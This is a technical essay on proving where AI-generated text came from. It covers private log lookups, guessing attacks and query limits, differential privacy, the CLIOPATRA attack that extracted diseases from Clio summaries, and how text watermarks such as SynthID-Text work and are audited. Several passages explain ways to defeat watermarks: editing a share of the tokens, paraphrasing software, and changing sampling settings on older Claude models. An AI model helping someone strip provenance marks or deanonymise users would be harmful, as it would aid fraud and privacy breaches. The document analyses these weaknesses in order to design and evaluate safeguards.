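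A certificate can help someone prove where a text came from. A student can show which paragraphs of an essay the model wrote. A customer who got dangerous advice from a chatbot can show that she didn't fake the conversation, even if the company would rather deny it. But the certificate still depends on the provider being honest about which model it ran. Song raises this objection to signed receipts in general, because the customer wants to detect cheating by the signer itself. And as with proofs of inference, a user can get a certificate for her own writing by asking the model to repeat it.

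The fraudster can throw his certificate away. His letter then looks like most other letters, which have no certificate because people wrote them, because they came from a model whose provider doesn't issue certificates, or because nobody downloaded one. A regulator therefore can't treat a missing certificate as evidence of anything. It still needs a log lookup or a watermark test to investigate someone who is hiding the origin of a text.

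## Limiting what a yes or no gives away

Even a fully private lookup can leak information through its answer. A yes means that some user received the text, and no protocol can hide that, because it is what the regulator asked for.

This does little harm when the regulator already holds the fraudster's letter, but more when the asker has made up the text to test a suspicion about one person. Suppose a manager thinks that an employee, Ana Ruiz, is about to leave. He submits "I, Ana Ruiz, resign from my position as payroll manager", and the service returns a yes. He may have learned her secret without seeing any records, or he may be wrong, since a colleague could have asked for the letter as a joke.

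Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) counts this kind of disclosure as a privacy harm, giving the example of showing that a named person used Claude to discuss their bankruptcy. Geneticists have the same problem with Beacons, services that let users check whether any genome in a private collection contains a given variant. *The Portuguese Beacon* (Oliveira, Sant’Ana and colleagues, 2026) points out that learning that someone's genome is in a collection is itself a breach of privacy and may reveal that the person has a disease.

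### Guessing one version at a time

Cloud storage companies often keep a single copy of identical files. If a file is already on the server, the user's software skips the upload, so the user can infer that somebody has stored it. In *Bandwidth-efficient Storage Services for Mitigating Side Channel Attack*, Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2017) describe how Alice could use this to learn Bob's salary. She knows the rest of his payroll file and that salaries are multiples of 1,000 between 5,000 and 15,000. She uploads all 11 possible versions and sees which one the server already has.

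The same trick would work on a log lookup. Suppose a clinic uses a model to fill in a standard letter, and the asker has a blank copy with gaps for a surname and a diagnosis. With 10,000 possible surnames and 200 diagnoses, there are 2 million versions. If the service answered 1,000 guesses a second, the asker could try them all in 33 minutes. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, that would take about five and a half years. The provider in the example deletes its records after 30 days, so the asker could try only 1.5% of the versions before the record of the letter was deleted.

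The limit protects a patient much less when the asker already knows the patient's surname, because only 200 versions remain and the asker can test them all on the first day.

These figures also assume that the service gives one verdict on the whole letter. If it reports a result for each eight-word fingerprint, and the gaps are in different passages, the asker can guess the surname and the diagnosis separately. That takes at most 10,000 + 200 guesses instead of 10,000 × 200, and the record numbers show whether both came from the same letter. Keeping only one window in 11 helps a little, because there is a 47% chance that the index contains none of the eight windows containing the surname. A similarity score also lets the asker guess the two separately, because a version with the right surname and the wrong diagnosis should score slightly higher than one with both wrong.

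| What the asker has | Most guesses needed | At 1,000 a second | At 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict per letter | 2,000,000 | 33 minutes | 2,000 days |
| Passage results or a similarity score | 10,200 | 10 seconds | 11 days |
| One verdict per letter, and the surname | 200 | 0.2 seconds | Under a day |

Replacing the passage results with a threshold doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the service answers yes only if some record shares at least five fingerprints with the text. The asker can submit four passages from the blank letter, which every copy contains, plus one guess. The answer is then yes only if the guess is right. Zuo and colleagues found a similar flaw in storage services that hide a match by always uploading a fixed amount of extra data, and recommended a random amount instead. A lookup service could randomize its threshold, but it would then give inconsistent answers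 about real letters near the threshold.

### What the controls cost

The provider can refuse short texts, which loses little because near-match searches already perform poorly below about 50 words. But length alone isn't enough. The clinic's letter may be 225 words long and still have only 2 million possible versions, which is as much uncertainty as 21 coin flips, compared with perhaps 300 for a freely written letter. The provider could instead require a minimum level of unpredictability, using the probabilities its model assigns to the text. In a private lookup it can't see the text, so the asker would have to calculate the figure and prove it's correct, which would take about as much computation as a proof of inference. The figure could also overstate how hard the letter is to guess, because the asker has a copy of the clinic's wording, which may be unpredictable to a model that hasn't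 been given it.

Another rule is to say yes only if at least K different users received the same text. Zhang, Mao and colleagues propose this for storage services in *Towards Thwarting Template Side-Channel Attacks in Secure Cloud Deduplications*. Those services benefit most from removing duplicates of widely shared files. In a log lookup, the rule would block the most useful answers, because the fraudster's letter probably went to one user.

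Query limits can depend on how much each answer reveals. Oliveira and colleagues give every user of their Beacon a separate budget for each person in the database. A yes about a common genetic variant uses little of the budget, while a yes about a rare one uses a lot. The service starts hiding a person once the user's yes answers would have had less than a chosen probability, p, of occurring if that person weren't in the database. Earlier research they cite found that giving random wrong answers and hiding the rarest variants made identification harder but didn't prevent it.

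With p set to 0.1, simulated attackers got an average of 20 answers before the service hid their target. The limit also affected honest researchers. In a database of 2,504 people, 30% of simulated researchers got a false no to their first query. This was much less of a problem in a database of 100,000 people, where researchers could make 32.5 queries on average.

This method wouldn't work for AI logs even with a larger database. Evidence about a genome builds up over many common variants, but a single match on a freely written letter is nearly conclusive. The first yes would exceed any sensible budget, so the service would give the regulator a false no. A lookup service therefore has to rely on simple caps and on choosing who may ask.

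*Federated discovery and sharing of genomic data using Beacons* recommends user agreements that forbid identifying people, along with restricted access for riskier data. Verifying each asker's identity also stops one person from multiplying a daily limit by opening more accounts, but can't stop several people from working together. Oliveira and colleagues calculate that five users who shared their answers could defeat even a budget of p = 0.5 if they knew its value, so the team keeps the value of its own budget secret.

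Vetting takes time. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups received reviewed summaries of about 250,000 conversations each, but no raw conversations. Anthropic found the process slow and resource-intensive. Approving a lookup should be easier than reviewing a research project, but many schools and small newsrooms would still struggle to qualify. An accredited official could still look up a former partner, so each query should include a case number and the name of the person making it.

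Coarse answers reveal less but are harder to use. A regulator who is told only "yes" can't tell a court whether five passages matched or all 20. But more detailed answers can expose private data. Some Beacons also report how common a variant is in their data, and *Beacon Reconstruction Attack* is about reconstructing genomes from such statistics.

Krishna and colleagues suggest letting a teacher search only the period in which students were working on an assignment, which reduces the number of records to search. But if askers can choose any period, they can keep halving it until they find the hour in which someone generated a text, which takes only ten queries for a text from the past 30 days. The provider could prevent this by offering only whole weeks.

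Delay slows this kind of step-by-step guessing. If the service answers once a day, ten successive guesses that each halve the remaining possibilities take ten days. But delay doesn't hinder someone who submits 200 possible diagnoses at once. Answering in daily batches would also reduce the computation needed for private information retrieval, but a bank trying to stop a payment may not be able to wait until the next day.

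### Spotting abuse in queries nobody can read

An audit record would help the provider notice someone guessing. Oliveira and colleagues store every restricted query with its answer, and treat an unusually long history as a warning sign. Krishna and colleagues also suggest analysing past queries for signs of an attack. But with an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), the provider receives only random-looking points, so it can't tell a regulator checking 200 complaints from one trying 200 diagnoses on the same patient.

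The provider can still keep those points for an auditor, such as a judge or a data protection authority, to check later. In the OPRF, the regulator sends B = r·H(x), where x is the text and r is a random number. If the auditor asks about a query, the regulator reveals x and r, and the auditor checks that they produce B. The regulator can't pretend that it asked about a different text, because it has no practical way to find an r that produces B from that text. The provider never sees x. This check reveals abuse only after it has happened, and the regulator has to keep a list of its inquiries, which is itself sensitive.

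A newsroom may also want to hide that it asked. Anonymous tokens allow this while still limiting the number of queries. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) traces them to Privacy Pass and explains that they can be built from OPRFs. The newsroom proves its identity once and picks, say, 100 random serial numbers. The provider applies its key to them without seeing them, which gives the newsroom a code for each one. Later, the newsroom submits one serial number and its code with each query. The provider can check that the code is genuine and unused, but can't tell whose it is.

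*STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems of this kind. Privacy Pass puts little load on the server, but the parties that issue and accept tokens could together identify users by timing. Systems based on zero-knowledge proofs avoid this but need more computation. STAR uses sealed hardware on the server and handles about 13,900 requests a second per processor core. That speed matters for a busy website, but a lookup service with a few thousand queries a day could easily handle the extra computation of zero-knowledge proofs and wouldn't have to trust the hardware.

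STAR also relies on an identity check at registration to stop one person from opening many accounts. Tokens keep an asker anonymous only if many organizations hold them. If only three newsrooms do, the provider can probably guess which one is asking. Tokens also make it harder to find out who misused the service, so they suit newsrooms better than public authorities, which should have to answer for their queries. Tokens limit how many guesses an asker can make, but 200 guesses about one patient may still fit within the limit.

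### Why differential privacy can't confirm a single text

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect what a system releases. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as quantifying the risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, apply it to summaries of chatbot conversations. They use the standard definition, which covers any two databases, D and D′, that differ by one record. For every possible set of results E, a system M must satisfy

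Pr[M(D) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Systems usually meet the condition by adding random noise to their results.

Now let D be the logs with the fraudster's letter, D′ the same logs without it, and E the answer yes. The left side is then the detection rate, and the probability on the right is the false positive rate for that letter:

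detection rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, a false positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, the service could detect at most 2.7% of the letters that were in the logs. To detect 90%, it would need an ε of at least 4.5. A court might prefer a false positive rate of one in a million, and detecting 90% would then require an ε of at least 13.7. At that level, a yes could multiply the odds that the letter was in the logs by 900,000, so the user would have almost no protection.

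Differential privacy hides whether any one record is present, which is what the regulator wants to know, so better engineering can't remove the conflict. Repeated queries weaken the protection further because their ε values add up. Ten answers with ε = 0.1 can together reveal as much as one with ε = 1.

Differential privacy works much better for totals, such as how many debt-collection letters a model wrote last month, because one letter hardly changes the result. (Watermarks can also support private estimates of how much of a large collection came from a model.)

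### Leaks from summaries of conversations

Providers also publish summaries of their logs, usually with less formal protection. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, uses language models to remove personal details, group similar conversations and describe each group. It drops small groups, and another model checks the descriptions for private information. *Clio* (2024) reports that an audit of 5,000 conversations found no groups that revealed private data.

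Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that a deliberate attack could defeat all these protections at once. They tested their own copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public dataset. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn their disease. In the most vulnerable version, which used Qwen models, the attacker extracted a disease from 65% of the target conversations, and nearly every answer was correct. With Claude models the figure was 17%, and every answer was correct. Educated guesses about the same people without Clio's summaries were right only about a fifth of the time.

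Larger samples were safer. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the attack succeeded on 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. The automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries that revealed a disease, and gave more than half of them its highest privacy rating. Differential privacy helped even at a very weak ε of 25, cutting the share of correct answers with Claude models from 100% to 48%, but it also made the summaries less useful.

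The attack depends on adding conversations to the logs, and Anthropic considers this "far out of proportion to the reward". An attacker wouldn't know when a study was sampling conversations, and the planted ones would have to be randomly selected and pass human review. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's data and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't test their kind of attack, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's details in advance. Nobody has shown that the attack works on the live system. Still, a provider shouldn't assume that several informal safeguards together provide strong protection, and should have outsiders attack its lookup service before opening it.

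### What a watermark verdict gives away

A watermark test's result depends only on the text and the key, so the manager's invented resignation letter would test negative (apart from chance errors) whether or not Ana Ruiz had asked the model for one. Guessing doesn't work on the clinic's letter either, because all 2 million versions would get almost the same result. In SynthID-Text, changing one token affects only the scores of that token and the next four.

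The verdict can still expose the person who handed in the text. A school knows whose essay it is testing, so it can infer from a positive result that the student probably used the model, perhaps only to correct her spelling. An employer could test a job application or a signed complaint in the same way. Query limits don't protect these people, because one query is enough to expose them. Protecting them requires rules about who may run the test, whether the person must be told, and what the tester may do with the result.

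## Testing for a statistical watermark instead of searching logs

A watermark test doesn't need a record of earlier outputs, because the provider embeds a statistical signal in the text when generating it. The provider stores a one-line secret key instead of a 19 TB fingerprint index.

To create a watermark, the provider's software computes each random number from the secret key and the few tokens just before it, instead of using arbitrary numbers. A detector with the key can recompute the numbers from the text alone and check whether the words follow them more closely than chance would explain. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players use the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves seem random, but someone who knows pi could recognise the sequence afterwards.

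### Red and green words

One of the simplest schemes comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It recolours the model's vocabulary before each new token:

1. The software hashes the previous token together with the key.
2. It uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, for example half and half.
3. It adds a fixed amount, δ (delta), to the model's raw score for every green token.
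4. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

Step 3 multiplies the odds of any green token against any red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 if δ is 2. The set of green tokens changes throughout the text, so readers won't notice the model overusing particular words. A stricter version bans red tokens, but then the model sometimes can't write "Obama" after "Barack".

The detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If a text has T tokens, g of them green, and the green list holds a share γ (gamma) of the vocabulary, the test computes

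z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

This is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the average for unwatermarked text.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested this on 200-token passages from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with half the vocabulary green and δ set to 2. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, or about 80%. A threshold of z = 4, which requires about 128 green tokens, caught 98.4% of them. Most of the passages it missed were predictable, typically text the model had memorised.

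### A worked test

Suppose a letter contains 300 independent word choices, and the green list always holds half the vocabulary. A writer who doesn't know the key hits green about as often as a tossed coin lands heads, so the letter should have around 150 greens. The exact chance of at least g greens is

P = [C(300, g) + C(300, g + 1) + … + C(300, 300)] / 2^300

where C(300, g) is the number of ways to pick g items out of 300. The regulator wants to wrongly flag at most one innocent letter in 100,000, or 10 in a million. A threshold of 187 greens just fails, at 11.4 in a million. A threshold of 188 gives 6.7 in a million.

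With only 50 choices, text without a watermark would have 40 or more greens 11.9 times in a million, which is too often, so the threshold is 41. The last column of the table shows how often the test would catch a watermarked text if each choice had an 80% chance of being green, as in the OPT experiment.

| Word choices | Greens expected by chance | Greens needed | Share needed | Innocent texts flagged | Watermarked texts caught |
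|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 188 | 63% | 6.7 in a million | Nearly all |
| 50 | 25 | 41 | 82% | 2.8 in a million | 44% |

Accepting more false alarms would let the regulator catch more short texts. For example, OpenAI's published detection rate of about 80% for 200-token passages is based on a false positive target of 1%, which is 1,000 times the limit used here.

The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent, which isn't true of repeated phrases. If "Barack Obama" happens to be green, a human-written article that uses the name 50 times gets 50 greens from one random choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

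### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's scheme, also computes a seed from the key and the preceding tokens. It then draws several candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities and runs a tournament between them. In each round, the seed determines a score of 0 or 1 for each token, and the candidate with the higher score advances. The software breaks ties at random.

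For example, after "Your payment is", the software might draw eight candidates: "overdue" five times, "late" twice and "unpaid" once.

1. In round one, "late" and "unpaid" score 1 and "overdue" scores 0. The four pairs are overdue–late, overdue–unpaid, late–overdue and overdue–overdue, so the winners are "late", "unpaid", "late" and "overdue".
2. In round two, "late" and "overdue" score 1 and "unpaid" scores 0. One "late" beats "unpaid", and "overdue" wins a random tie-break against the other "late".
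3. In round three, "overdue" scores 1 and "late" scores 0, so the model writes "overdue".

The winning word scored 0, 1 and 1. To test a text, the detector looks up these scores for every token and takes their average. With m rounds and T tokens,

score = (sum of all the 0s and 1s) / (m × T)

Scores should average 0.5 for text from elsewhere and more for watermarked text. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds per token, which gives 9,000 scores for a 300-token letter. *TextSeal* (2026) converts the total into a z-value like the one above. If the 9,000 scores behave like independent coin tosses, a threshold of about 0.522 for the average gives a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Each extra round adds evidence but uses up some of the randomness in the model's choice, so later rounds add less.

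Thirty rounds would require drawing over a billion candidates per token, but the software can instead calculate how the tournament would change each token's probability. On Gemma 7B, an open Google model, the 30-round watermark increased the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%.

### What "distortion-free" means

A watermark is distortion-free, or non-distortionary, if it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over all possible seeds. For a next token x, with seed r,

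average over r of p_watermarked(x, given r) = p(x)

Suppose the model would write "overdue" 90% of the time and "late" 10% of the time. The key favours both words or neither in half of all cases, only "late" in a quarter, and only "overdue" in a quarter. The table shows how often the model writes "late" in each case.

| Words the key favours | Red-green, δ = 2 | One tournament round |
|---|---|---|
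| Both or neither | 10% | 10% |
| Only "late" | 45% | 19% |
| Only "overdue" | 1.5% | 1% |
| Average | 17% | 10% |

The red-green scheme makes the less likely word more common overall, so it distorts the text. The tournament shifts the probability in each case, but the shifts cancel out. *Scalable watermarking* proves this for tournaments with two competitors per match. Matches with more competitors give a stronger watermark but distort the text.

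The guarantee holds on average, so the watermark can still affect individual responses. For a given key and run of preceding tokens, it favours the same words every time. If those tokens recur within a response, this bias can cause repeating loops. SynthID-Text avoids this by switching the watermark off whenever a run of preceding tokens repeats within a response. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorem that this method extends the guarantee from single tokens to a whole response.

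The usual setting doesn't extend the guarantee across responses. If a thousand tenants each ask for a letter about a broken boiler, their letters will vary somewhat less than they would without a watermark. The software could store the runs it used in earlier responses, but this would weaken detection and increase the computing needed to generate text.

Google DeepMind also tested whether users noticed a difference. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked version of Gemini and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared feedback on about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness,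 helpfulness or overall quality.

This is strong evidence that the watermark doesn't make Gemini's answers noticeably worse on average. But the rates cover only responses that users chose to rate, and a thumbs-up can't show whether a careful writer would have preferred a different adjective.

### Exact passages, code and proofreading

A tournament has no effect if all the candidates are the same word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the model will write "Mathematica" regardless of the key. That word still counts in the test, but it matches the key only half the time, so it dilutes the evidence from the words around it.

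Suppose the model's free choices in a 300-token letter are green 80% of the time and its forced ones half the time. If there are F free choices, the expected number of greens is

150 + 0.3 × F

The letter needs about 127 free choices to reach 188 greens on average. A chatty letter might have that many, but one that mostly quotes a contract would not. Dathathri and colleagues note that the next word tends to be more predictable in larger or more advanced models and in models trained on human feedback. The results for OPT-1.3B may therefore overstate how well the method works on such models.

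The same problem affects code. Most of a line such as "for (i=0; i<n; i++)" is determined once the programmer has decided what it should do. According to Anthropic, code generally carries less of the watermark than some other kinds of text, though comments can still carry it.

Light proofreading leaves even less to detect. If a tenant writes a 300-token letter and the model changes 15 tokens, about 143 of the other 285 will be green by chance. Even if all 15 corrections were green, the total would be about 158, well short of 188. A positive result on a proofread text therefore usually means that the model rewrote much of it. In a translation, however, the model chooses every word, so a letter written by a person in Polish and translated by the model into English can test positive throughout.

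### Loss through editing and paraphrase

Editing replaces words that match the key with words that match only by chance. With SynthID-Text's four-token window, it also disturbs the scores of the next four tokens, so a token's evidence survives only if that token and the previous four are all unchanged. If the fraudster changes a share p of the tokens at random, the surviving share is

(1 − p)^5

Changing a tenth of the tokens leaves 59% of the evidence, and changing a quarter leaves 24%. If a 300-choice letter began with 240 greens, the lighter edit would reduce the expected count to about 203, which still passes the test. The heavier edit would reduce it to about 171, which does not pass.

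OpenAI's detection rate shows a similar drop, from about 80% to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words, as Rijo reports.

Longer texts can lose more green tokens and still be detected. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text from the version of their scheme that bans red tokens. An attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens, choosing each so that it and the next token both turn red. That still leaves 600 green tokens and a z-value of 6.3, far above the threshold. However, their scheme sets each red list from only the previous token, so each edit removes less evidence than it would with a four-token window.

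A fraudster could use software to paraphrase the text instead of editing it by hand. Search Engine Journal's *Claude’s Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship* describes a 2025 paraphrasing attack that defeated seven recent watermarks almost every time, at a cost of $0.88 per million tokens, or about 0.03 cents for the 300-token letter. The article also mentions a 2024 attack that could remove or forge watermarks for under $50. Neither study tested Claude's watermark.

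### How Anthropic marks Claude's text

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, after the EU's rules on marking AI-generated content took effect on 2 August. The watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic applies it worldwide because the company doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. The watermark appears in text from Claude's apps, from the API, and from Claude accessed through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

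Anthropic rolled out its text watermark over several months. It promised to mark models launched on or after 2 August from their first day and to add older ones later. The EU gave providers until 2 December to mark older models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Claude-Wasserzeichen nun für ältere Modelle* that Anthropic extended the watermark to Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on 3 November. By early December, the table in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2.

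If the fraudster used Sonnet 4.6 in October 2026, his letter has no watermark, but the same request to the same model in late November would probably have produced a watermarked letter. A negative result therefore means little unless the regulator knows roughly when the fraudster generated the letter.

Another gap affects six of the older models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6. Their text may lack a reliable watermark if a developer changes the temperature, top_p or top_k, which control how the software draws each token. Google DeepMind's published version of SynthID-Text works at any temperature above zero, so the gap probably comes from how Anthropic added the watermark to these models. A fraudster using the API could exploit it by changing one of these settings.

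Anthropic says a Claude text might also test negative for other reasons, including being short, heavily edited or later translated. It calls a positive result "not fully conclusive" because Claude may only have processed the text and someone may have changed it later. The detector is in private preview, open to organisations that Anthropic approves.

Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor the key contains anything that could identify a user, an organisation or a chat. This is consistent with the published method, in which the key and the preceding words determine the pattern. But a provider could in principle give each customer a different key and identify the author by checking which key matches the watermark. An outsider with only a finished text can't rule this out.

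### Objections from users

Some of the strongest criticism of watermarking came from writers. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argues that "no two synonyms carry the *exact* same meaning". "Leaping at a chance" means nearly the same as "jumping at an opportunity", but he wants a model to choose the most precise words every time. He accepts that a model must trade quality against speed and cost, which also matter to the user, but he objects that a watermark sacrifices quality for someone else's purpose.

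Anthropic replies that the watermark only affects choices that would have been made at random anyway, and that it wouldn't make Claude use a word that wasn't already a candidate. The company says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, and it cites Google's experiment with Gemini.

Gruber describes a red-green scheme, which pushes a model towards words it would otherwise choose less often. A distortion-free tournament, on average, picks a weaker word over the best one no more often than ordinary random sampling does. This answers much of his objection if Claude uses the distortion-free setting, but outsiders can't confirm that because Anthropic hasn't published its settings or the data from its internal tests.

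Programmers worried that a watermark would unavoidably degrade generated code, which *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) identifies as the most prominent complaint. Anthropic says it doesn't apply the watermark where the code requires an exact term. The tournament also draws its candidates from the model's own probabilities, so on average a wrong symbol should be no more likely than without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues still consider it "rational for users to fill the gap with worst-case assumptions" when nobody independent can check a company's assurances.

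Search Engine Journal cites reports of users who objected to the watermark because they didn't want others to detect that they had used AI on their own work. It also cites reports of open-source projects to disrupt the watermark. Users can't turn the watermark off. In an example from Axios, a press office that uses Claude to tidy or translate a release its staff wrote may end up publishing it with an AI signature.

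Anthropic's answer that the watermark can't identify anyone addresses only part of this concern. People who publish or submit work under their own names, like companies that issue press releases, are already identified. Their concern is that readers might treat a sign of AI processing as proof that a machine wrote the text.

### An audit without the key

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to check without the key whether Claude's text was watermarked. A watermark with a fixed key favours the same next tokens after the same preceding tokens. He therefore asked the model to complete a sentence with one of four words, such as the names of fruits, and varied both the start of the sentence and the number just before the blank. If the model favours the same fruit after a certain number, however the sentence starts, it may be using a watermark.

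An established version of this test detected no watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was watermarked. Desyatirikov then showed on an open model how a test could miss a working watermark. If the software treats words in the user's prompt as already used, it turns the watermark off when the model repeats them, and the test checks those repeated words.

He redesigned the test so that the model had to assemble a 40-digit number itself. On Fable, the share of answers naming one fruit then varied by 57 percentage points between numbers. It varied by 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Sonnet 5, neither of which had a watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and did so more often for some numbers than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance.

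In November, after Anthropic had listed the other two models as watermarked, Desyatirikov repeated the test. Sonnet 5's variation rose from 12 to 47 points. The pattern was nearly the same as Fable's, and there were no refusals. Haiku 4.5 still showed no sign of a watermark, and he couldn't explain why. An open model without a watermark had varied by 59 points, so a large variation alone is weak evidence of one. The change in Sonnet 5 is better evidence because the prompts and the model's name had stayed the same. He concludes that a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's results, though only Anthropic's detector could confirm that a given response carries one.

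### What Google and OpenAI mark

Google DeepMind says it has watermarked text from the Gemini app and website since 2024. It has also released the SynthID-Text software for other developers.

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the watermark covers eligible users in the European Union (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent). API customers anywhere can opt in. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI found in its own tests that editing can weaken the watermark.

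| Provider | Text it says it watermarks | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 Claude models, worldwide | Text from before each model's start date; changed settings on six older models |
| Google | Gemini app and website | Text from products outside that statement |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible EU users; API customers who opt in | Users outside the EU; API customers who don't opt in |

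Meta and Microsoft have signed the same EU code, but Search Engine Journal found no text-marking policy from either company as of 13 August 2026.

Each provider's detector needs that provider's key, so the regulator may have to ask several companies about one letter. A fraudster who uses OpenAI's models through the API has no reason to opt in to watermarking.

### Testing text that has no watermark

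A provider can't add a watermark to text already in circulation, but *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of evidence that requires no user logs. Language models memorize examples from late in training better than those from early in training, and developers usually shuffle the examples randomly. If a text reflects that random order more than chance would explain, it probably came from that model or one derived from it.

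One version of the test splits the training data into successive blocks and checks whether the text shares more phrases with later blocks than with earlier ones. This version needs several hundred thousand tokens of text, equivalent to more than a thousand letters of the length the regulator holds. It might suit investigating a social media account with years of posts.

The other version needs only a few hundred tokens of text. The developer repeats the last part of the training run, perhaps 1%, several times, shuffling the examples each time. It then checks whether the text is unusually probable under the original model compared with these retrained copies. The regulator's 300-token letter might just be long enough.

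Retraining even 1% of a large commercial model several times would be expensive, although the developer could reuse the copies for later texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues worked with open models far smaller than today's leading chatbots, so a developer would need to test the method on its own model before relying on it. The developer must also have recorded the order of the model's training data.

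## Running a watermark test without handing over the text or trusting the provider

A watermark test doesn't involve other users' conversations, but the regulator has to send its letter to the company that holds the key and trust the company's answer. Luan and colleagues point out that Google's SynthID detector works this way, with people uploading the text they want to check to a portal run by Google.

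If the regulator had the provider's watermark key, it could test the text itself, without showing it to the provider or trusting the provider's result. But anyone who later obtained the key could see which words carry the watermark and replace them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways for the provider to apply its key to a text it can't see, or to prove that it ran the test correctly. They have also tried to build watermarks that anyone can test with a public key.

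### A blind test with VOW

VOW, the system Luan and colleagues built, combines a red-green watermark with a VOPRF, the blinding protocol described earlier for log lookups.

Before marking any text, the provider signs and publishes a set-up record. This contains a public key that matches the secret watermark key and a list of the products whose output the provider says it marks. It also fixes how to split a text into tokens, how to count them, what share should be green by chance (half) and how strict the test is. The provider therefore can't switch to a more convenient key or rule once it knows who is asking.

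The test then runs as follows:

1. The regulator checks the signature on the record and pairs each token of its letter with the two tokens before it. In "We regret to inform you", it pairs "to" with "We regret" and "inform" with "regret to". A 300-token letter gives at most 298 pairs, and repeated pairs count once.
2. It blinds every pair with a fresh random number and sends them all together.
3. The provider applies its key to each blinded pair and returns the results, with one 64-byte proof for the whole batch.
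4. The regulator checks the proof against the published key and stops if it fails.
5. It removes its random numbers, which leaves a value between 0 and 1 for each pair. A value below 0.5 makes the pair green.
6. It counts the green pairs and calculates how often an unmarked text would have at least that many.

At a false positive limit of 1 in 100,000, at least 187 of the 298 pairs must be green for the regulator to conclude that the text carries the watermark. The provider does not learn the count or the verdict.

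This required changing the watermark. The original red-green scheme divides the whole vocabulary before each token, and testing that blindly would need a private set intersection, which takes more work as the vocabulary grows. VOW colours each pair separately, so a single VOPRF evaluation is enough to determine each pair's colour.

### What the regulator can show a court

Luan and colleagues prove three properties, including input privacy and soundness. Input privacy means that if two texts have the same number of pairs, the provider can't tell from the messages which one the regulator is testing, even with unlimited computing power. Soundness means that a dishonest provider can stop a test but has only a negligible chance of getting a wrong result past the regulator's checks. For example, if the provider tried to change a count of 240 greens to 150, the proof would fail.

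The third property is transferable evidence. The regulator keeps the blinded pairs, the replies, the proof and its random numbers. If it gives these to a court along with the letter, the court's expert can rebuild every step from the set-up record and should reach the same count. The expert has to see the letter but doesn't need the watermark key or the provider's help.

The evidence covers only the text and set-up record that the regulator chose. A regulator could seek a negative result by submitting a short excerpt, or a positive one by trying several set-up records and reporting only the one that worked. Trying 20 records raises the chance of an accidental positive from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5,000. Luan and colleagues therefore say that an audit policy must fix the text and the record before the test.

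The set-up record is also only the provider's promise about which outputs it watermarks. To check that promise, someone has to collect outputs from the named products and test them. If the key has leaked, or the provider uses it elsewhere, a positive result no longer shows that the text came from those products.

### What VOW costs and what it gives away

In tests with a small Qwen model of 3 billion parameters, VOW detected 93.6% of marked texts at 100 tokens and 99.4% at 200. These rates are for the same strict setting at which it wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked texts. Testing a 500-token text took 62 milliseconds of computing time, about half as long as the fastest ordinary red-green detector in the comparison. The messages are about 13.5 times the size of the text, or roughly 19 KB for the regulator's letter.

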